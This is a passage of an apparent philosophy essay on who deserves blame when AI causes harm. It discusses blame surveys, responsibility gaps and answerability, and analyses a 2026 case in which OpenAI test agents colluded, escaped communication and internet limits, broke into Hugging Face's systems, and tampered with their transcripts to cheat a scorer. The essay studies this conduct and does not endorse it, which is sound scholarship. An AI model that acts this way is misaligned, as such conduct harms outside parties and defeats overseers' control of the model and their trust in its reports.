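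In one study, a user either told an AI to make money by hacking accounts or just told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In a third version the AI chose both the goal and the method. Another study reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

| Who did what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
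| Human orders AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders human to hack | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed an AI much more when it chose to hack than when it followed orders, but blamed it no more if it also chose the goal. This resembles how people usually treat a subordinate, except that a human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders still received a blame rating of 87. Participants may have thought that the human could refuse and the AI could not.

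People blamed the human more than the AI in every role that both occupied. For choosing to hack, the human's blame score was 94 and the AI's was 74; for obeying an order to hack, the scores were 87 and 47. This conflicts with Meier and colleagues' finding that people hold autonomous machines to the same standard as humans, though the comparison is imperfect. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the second group was seven years older on average. The group sizes they report for the first of these studies also add up to slightly more than the number of people they say they recruited.

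Two further studies added agents to the story. One added the AI's developer, who either released the AI despite knowing that it could attack banks or never tested it for this. Participants assigned the developer a large causal role in both versions. Where the AI had chosen to hack, adding the developer significantly lowered ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI. In the other study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, while blame was 70 for the model and 79 for the tool.

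The user's request was equally innocent in both descriptions. Participants could also give everyone as much blame as they liked, so they could blame the components without blaming the user less.

### Where the blame goes if the AI can't take it

A court can't order an AI system to pay damages, so a juror who blames the system has to decide what to do with its share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then told participants that the AI could not legally bear any fault and asked them to divide it again.

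Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both of their stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI at least once. This was most common in the stories where an AI leaked a manuscript or deleted a business's data. Participants' blame for the AI in a story was barely related to how much they attributed planning, self-control or feelings to the AI systems they use in daily life. This doesn't contradict Kneer and Stuart's findings, because they varied what the robot in their story could do.

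Three participants gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript at first but then reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second raised everyone's share in proportion, and the third blamed the company less than before. Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. By this definition, leakage occurred in 73% of the 97 cases in which someone had blamed the AI, or 27% if proportional increases don't count.

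The higher figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's fault, a moral and legal claim that the experiment doesn't test. The lower figure is more neutral but may include people who changed their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still available to blame. Even so, the third participant's answers would matter in court. If the victim's damages fell in proportion to her own fault, she would lose 25% of them instead of 10%, even though her conduct hadn't changed.

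### Reading blame as a symptom

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that institutions should treat blame of AI as evidence about what went wrong. They think AI systems can't be morally responsible, but that it is a mistake to dismiss blaming them as scapegoating, because people's complaints may point to decisions by designers, companies or regulators.

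Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Patients' families allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park sort blame of AI into three kinds, which one can illustrate with complaints that a patient or doctor might make in such a case:

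| Kind of blame | Possible complaint | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "Nobody can tell me why it turned me down" | The system isn't transparent enough |
| Diminished control | "I disagreed with it but couldn't overrule it" | The system has taken over decisions that people should make |
| Condemnation | "It should never put a patient's life at risk" | The system has violated a shared norm |

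Of the three categories of complaint, only condemnation is directly about a broken norm, though the other two often imply one, such as a duty to explain decisions to patients. The categories draw on earlier research, but the article reports no new experiment on whether they help investigators find the real fault. One complaint could easily fit all three categories, and a complaint can be wrong about the cause. For example, a patient who can't see how a system works may suspect the algorithm when a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis. The categories seem most useful for deciding what to investigate first, because an explanation won't satisfy a doctor who needed the power to overrule the system.

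### Can a survey settle who is responsible?

People's reactions are the right evidence for some questions about responsibility. Brennan and his co-authors hold that norms depend on people's attitudes. If they are right, researchers could find out whether a city has a norm against driverless taxis edging through red lights by asking residents whether they would blame a taxi that did this, and whether they think others would. Asking both questions would also reveal a norm that people enforce but privately reject.

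How much people blame the taxi or its maker doesn't show whether either deserves blame. The neighbours of the woman who hid a runaway in her barn would probably have rated her close to 6 out of 6 for blame in a survey.

Averages also hide disagreement. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 participants gave the user who innocently asked the AI for money an average blame rating of 45, with a standard deviation of 35. With ratings that spread out, many participants must have thought the user hardly blameworthy, and many must have thought the opposite. A company that took 45 as the public's view would be relying on a moderate judgment that few participants may have held.

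Philosophers sometimes use ordinary judgements as evidence about what concepts such as intention mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* cites research suggesting that these judgements can depend on the order of the cases or on unrelated emotions, which is a reason not to accept them uncritically. In *Philosophy's New Challenge*, Pinillos, Smith and colleagues found that people judging cases like the chairman's were more likely to answer as philosophers do when they had better conditions for thinking. This suggests giving less weight to first reactions, such as those of people questioned in a park, though it doesn't show that the philosophers are right.

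We can sometimes tell that a reaction is unreliable without settling any deep moral question. The user who asked an AI for money had the same duties, knowledge and alternatives whether the story described the AI as one system or as two components, so blaming the user 50 under the first description and 28 under the second can't both be right.

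## Can a machine itself be responsible for breaking a norm?

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI for hacking a bank, which may have been as mistaken as blaming a printer. Whether it was depends on what the machine can do, and it may be capable of one kind of responsibility but not another.

- A machine *represents* a norm if it can tell whether an action would break the norm and can let this affect what it does. A chess program does this with the rules of chess.
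- It makes sense to treat a machine as *answerable* if people can ask it to justify what it did, and it can give its reasons and respond to objections.
- A machine *deserves blame* only if it can also understand moral reasons and control its actions in light of them, which is Wallace's condition for being responsible. Some philosophers add that it must be able to suffer.

Having beliefs and desires isn't enough for blame. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, assume that many AI systems already act on something like beliefs and desires. But they point out that toddlers and many animals do too, and that it is an open question whether it makes sense to blame them.

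### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and no human had told them to attack another company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned about the agents during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

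Each agent had to obtain a secret answer by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Its instructions said it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

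Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could pass off a cheated answer as an honest one. This was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answer, which most of them already had.

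The agents broke the test's rule about methods and OpenAI's limits on communication and internet access. They also broke the much more general norm against entering other people's computers without permission. Some falsified parts of the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only in small trials. OpenAI had relied on regimentation, trying to keep the agents apart by making communication impossible. When that failed, compliance depended on the agents themselves.

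Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and went public the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI and the outside investigators each published their findings on the same day in August.

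OpenAI therefore answered to Hugging Face and the public, while the agents answered to nobody. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts of the agents' reasoning but could not question the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The inquiry was also limited as a way of holding OpenAI to account. It did not cover the company's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

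### Did the agents know what they were doing?

The transcripts are good evidence that the agents represented norms. One agent noted that using a leaked login to attack another company was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. It paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. The agents joined the attack because they thought doing so would help the others cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

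The agents even developed norms of their own. An agent could announce a "hold" to ask the others to leave something alone, or it could veto a plan. One agent kept a hold even after noticing that many others were ignoring it, which Bicchieri's conditional followers would not do. Agents apologised for raising false alarms, and one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. This looks very much like the behaviour of a group whose members answer to one another, but the models had learned from a great deal of human writing, so the agents may only have been imitating how people in teams talk.

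The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs denies that machines can answer for what they do. As Rigley (2022) summarises his argument in *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a machine asked why it did something can at best describe what caused its output, whereas a responsible person gives reasons that could justify an action. Altehenger and Menges agree about current systems, including large language models, and conclude that nobody can yet have a proper moral conversation with one.

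The transcripts make this harder to accept as a general claim. "Yet goal solution" is a terrible justification, but the agent seems to be weighing it against the objection it has just raised. Still, such notes may not show why the agent actually acted as it did. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The agents' reasons may therefore look better in the published account than they were.

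Someone who has to answer for an action must also be willing to tell the truth about it. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scoring program, not people. Still, an employer would hardly accept a worker's account of an accident if the worker had been looking for ways to alter the log.

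### Could an agent deserve blame?

To meet Wallace's condition, the agents must have been able to understand moral reasons and act on them. One agent concluded that what another had uploaded was malicious and decided to stay out of the attack, so refusing was at least possible. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. A single refusal among so many could be due to chance, since copies of the same model don't always respond in the same way.

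A better test would be to change the moral reasons and see whether the agents' behaviour changed. For example, a simulated attack could endanger hospital patients instead of a company's data. If just as many agents joined, their remarks about ethics would seem to have little influence on what they did. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

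Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that people should take Strawson's objective attitude towards AI systems, which means managing or repairing them instead of resenting them. He defends this for three senses of responsibility:

- *attributability*, or whether an action reflects the agent's own character or values;
- *answerability*, or whether the agent can be asked to justify it;
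- *accountability*, or whether others may hold the agent to demands and react when it ignores them.

On this view, AI poses no special threat to our ways of assigning responsibility, which already exempt some agents from resentment.

Tollon's conclusion seems right about accountability, at least for the agents in July. It is less obviously right about attributability, because these agents were fairly consistently inclined to help peers. Strawson also thought that people could temporarily take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for instance when making policy. So the fact that this attitude is appropriate towards AI systems doesn't show that resenting them would be a mistake. Whether it would be depends on which abilities the systems lack, and they may not always lack them.

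In "How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy" (2024), Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems could deserve blame. The philosopher Christian List sees no reason in principle why a machine built from electronic hardware could not be a moral agent. This is plausible, since it is hard to see why the material should matter if the abilities are the same. But these arguments don't show that any existing machine deserves blame.

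In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow doubts that a machine could be responsible at all. He argues that an agent can be responsible only if others could punish it, and that nobody can punish a machine because it can't suffer. On this view, whether an agent deserves blame depends too much on how punishment would affect it. A thief who wouldn't mind prison can still deserve blame for stealing. The stronger reason not to blame the agents in July is that we have so little evidence that moral reasons could move them.

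### The responsibility gap

If the agents don't deserve blame, perhaps nobody does. This problem rarely arises with simpler machines. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, cites a 1983 case in which an American jury awarded $10 million after a robot killed a man. Nobody had to decide whether the robot was at fault, because people had determined how it would move.

In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't predict what the machines will do, because their behaviour depends on what they have learned as well as on their design. He concluded that it would be unfair to hold those people responsible, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*. Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, since their programmers and commanders may both be unable to control whom the weapons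 kill.

The argument relies on what Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. The people involved must have had enough control over the outcome and enough knowledge of what might happen. The argument's strength depends on how specific this knowledge has to be. In June, probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the company's agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. But the owner of a dog that bites can be responsible for its next bite without knowing in advance who the victim will be.

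OpenAI had more general warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity made an internal service fail. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company therefore could have noticed the attack, but had chosen to run these tests with fewer safeguards.

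It would be unfair to treat everything in the August report as something that OpenAI knew in June. For example, the company found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. It found this by rechecking old records with a monitor that it had improved after the attack.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or see how significant it was. If so, the people who could have stopped the tests lacked this information, and those who had it may not have had the authority to act. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggested judging a group by its members' pooled knowledge when the members can easily share it. That standard seems fair for a single company, which decides how its teams report to one another. The attack therefore fits Matthias's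 argument poorly, although a company that had watched closely and seen nothing unusual would have a much better case for using it.

In a follow-up paper, "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", Tigard rejects the gap more generally. He argues that the practice of holding others responsible is flexible enough to include new technologies. People already respond in different ways to children, companies and strangers, and could develop ways of responding to machines. He admits that this would fall short of the full responsibility people assign to one another. His argument shows that we needn't be helpless when an AI system causes harm, but Matthias could still reply that nobody deserves blame for it.

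### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks that AI makes too many people responsible, not too few, as Matthias holds. He is concerned with answerability rather than blame. He starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and failed.

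Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. It is enough that a person

- caused a harm or contributed to it, and
- had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

The person need not have been careless. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. A father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver can no longer protect the child, but he can do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

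In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a driverless car speed up when the road looks clear. The software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault. On Kiener's view, both are answerable for the whole crash, because people don't divide answerability between them. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but doesn't remove it.

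Engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives all have duties to guard against harm from AI, so a single accident may leave dozens of people answerable. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because questioning them all is impractical but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener says that it may be appropriate to question people with a higher degree of responsibility first, so singling them out isn't arbitrary. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face could reasonably start with whoever decided to run the tests with fewer safeguards and whoever knew about the messages in May, and only later question someone who had maintained a minor piece of software. Kiener has also argued that a suitably placed person can *take* responsibility by declaring it, which on his present view allows others to question that person without injustice. A company that publishes an account of what went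 wrong does something similar on behalf of its staff, but its account may leave out facts that would embarrass particular people.

Heinrichs also begins with the large number of people involved but is less hopeful. According to Rigley, he thinks that no single person can reasonably answer for everything an AI system does. The people who built it don't form a responsible group either, because their only connection is that they worked on the same machine, and they join, leave and change roles. He recommends that ethicists stop using the word "responsibility" for everything and ask separately about accountability, liability or blame. For example, a data scientist might be accountable for a bias in the data but not for every decision the system makes.

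This is good advice. In the case of the break-in, whether OpenAI should pay for Hugging Face's losses is a different question from whether anyone at OpenAI was negligent, and neither answer settles whether the agents could justify themselves. But Heinrichs's objection to group responsibility applies better to scattered developers who never meet than to a company. OpenAI's employees work under common management, and the company can keep records, change its procedures and pay compensation.

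Separating these questions also shows the limits of Kiener's proposal. He suggests that a fair system of answerability might leave no need for other kinds of responsibility, but he allows that blame may be appropriate if people's answers reveal a fault. That exception could cover many of the cases that matter most. The lorry driver's "I did my best" is enough because it is true, but if he had ignored a warning light for six weeks, the parents would want more than an explanation.

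### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges leave open whether AI systems can be blameworthy and ask whether blaming them could still be useful. They consider six things that blame does for people:

| Function of blame | Does it work when the target is an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Giving the guilty what they deserve | No, because blame doesn't harm the system |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, if the system can learn from blame |
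| Starting a conversation about the wrong | Yes, at least among people |
| Protesting on behalf of the victim | Yes |
| Signalling one's own values | Yes |
| Adjusting a relationship | Yes, for example by no longer relying on the system |

Altehenger and Menges's main example is a driverless car that puts a quick journey above pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, pedestrians can insist that their safety matters and show one another that they care about it, even if the car never notices. Altehenger and Menges compare this to condemning slaveholders who died long ago. They conclude that there is a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

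They also reply to the objection that it is unfair to blame something that isn't blameworthy. Such blame is usually unfair because it hurts someone who doesn't deserve it, and they think that blame doesn't hurt an AI system. This reply answers the objection but doesn't give a reason to blame AI systems, so their case depends on the list of functions.

The comparison with slaveholders shows that blame can be worthwhile even if its target can't respond, but it is weaker than it looks. Slaveholders were people who could have understood what was wrong with slavery, which is part of why condemning them makes sense. Pedestrians could protest just as well by saying that the car's priorities are unacceptable and that its manufacturer should change them as by blaming the car. Kneer and Stuart's participants made a similar distinction, since they could think a robot's action was wrong without blaming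 the robot much.

Adjusting a relationship is the most promising function of blame, because it depends on the system's priorities. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI butler that starts to neglect the staff rota to search the internet for bargains. Its owners stop trusting it with the rota, much as they would a human butler. OpenAI similarly quarantined the research model after the attack. But people also stop using a ladder with a broken rung, so withdrawing trust isn't always blame. It is closer to blame when people withdraw trust because of what the system was trying to do.

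Blaming the machine could also let its designers off too easily. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is sometimes a reason to blame only the designers. They add that in some cases no human will be at fault, and that in others it may be important to show solidarity with a victim immediately, when the real culprit isn't available. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents had carried out the attack, five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. Condemning the agents during those five days would not have reduced OpenAI's responsibility. After the announcement, it could easily have distracted people from asking why the tests had so few safeguards.

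### Sanctions for something that doesn't suffer

A sanction can work without causing suffering. Tigard notes that courts fine corporations, although a corporation can't feel guilt. Fines work on corporations because the people who run them care about money and can change what the company does. A fine on an AI system would change its behaviour only if the loss affected its owners or its training. List suggests that insurance or other assets could back an AI system, so that it or its legal representatives could pay compensation. This would help victims, but the money would come from whoever paid for the insurance.

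For an agent that pursues a score, a sanction can simply be a lower score. The agents in July already faced one, since their instructions said that they would fail if they used the wrong method. It isn't hard to see why this didn't deter them. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, and the scoring program detects cheating with probability $p$. If the task is impossible, an honest agent scores 0. A cheat can expect

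$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times 0 = 1-p$$

so cheating is better unless detection is certain. The penalty for cheating was no worse than the result of being honest. To change this, a designer could subtract a penalty $f$ from the score of an agent caught cheating, which deters if $f > (1-p)/p$. Alternatively, the designer could give a reward $r$ to an agent that admits it can't do the task, which makes honesty better if $r > 1-p$.

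| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for cheating | Reward needed for admitting defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 0.11 | More than 0.1 |
| 50% | More than 1 | More than 0.5 |
| 10% | More than 9 | More than 0.9 |

OpenAI likewise names difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one cause of the attack. But the calculation assumes that each agent cares only about its own score. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something that would help the others, so penalizing them individually would affect them less. A larger penalty might also make agents try harder to avoid detection.

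Altehenger and Menges are hopeful that blame can change a machine's behaviour. A human could reprogram a system after people complain about it, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. They add that machines have some advantages, since a machine that has learned from blame won't give in to temptation, and a well-programmed one won't respond to criticism by accusing others. The agents in July show how much depends on the programming. They expected the scoring program to disqualify them for cheating, and many responded by looking for ways to hide it.

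On Strawson's view, changing an agent's incentives usually doesn't count as holding it responsible, because people who adjust a machine's rewards are managing it. Darwall would add that the usefulness of a penalty is the wrong kind of reason for holding anyone responsible. Vargas's account is more open to this, because he justifies blame by its tendency to produce agents that recognise moral considerations and act on them. By that standard, an agent that learns only that scoring programs catch a certain trick hasn't been held responsible. Training is more like bringing up a child if the agent learns to leave other people's computers alone because they belong to other people, and does so when nobody is checking. Even then, a parent eventually listens to the child's side, whereas an agent that can't dispute the penalty is still only being trained.

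It is also hard to sanction only the agents that broke the norm. A large share of the agents stopped running on 12 July, before OpenAI knew what they had done, so the company could not have sanctioned them individually. It could instead quarantine the model and change how it trained later ones. The quarantine affected every copy, probably including the one that refused to take part. It would be outrageous to punish people this way, but quarantine is a sensible way to contain a dangerous product, and nobody needs to show that each copy deserved it.

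*Responsibility for Societies of Agents* (Conte and Paolucci, 2004) holds an agent responsible for a harm that it had the power to prevent, whether or not it caused the harm, and even if it let the harm happen because of its own peculiar preferences. The agent may then have to give reasons, repair the damage and perhaps accept a punishment. The agents in July left some reasons behind, but they could not compensate Hugging Face, and a punishment would have had no effect on them once they had stopped running. OpenAI could do all three. It also chose how to train the agents, which tasks to give them and how closely to watch them, so a sanction on the company would affect people who could prevent the next attack.
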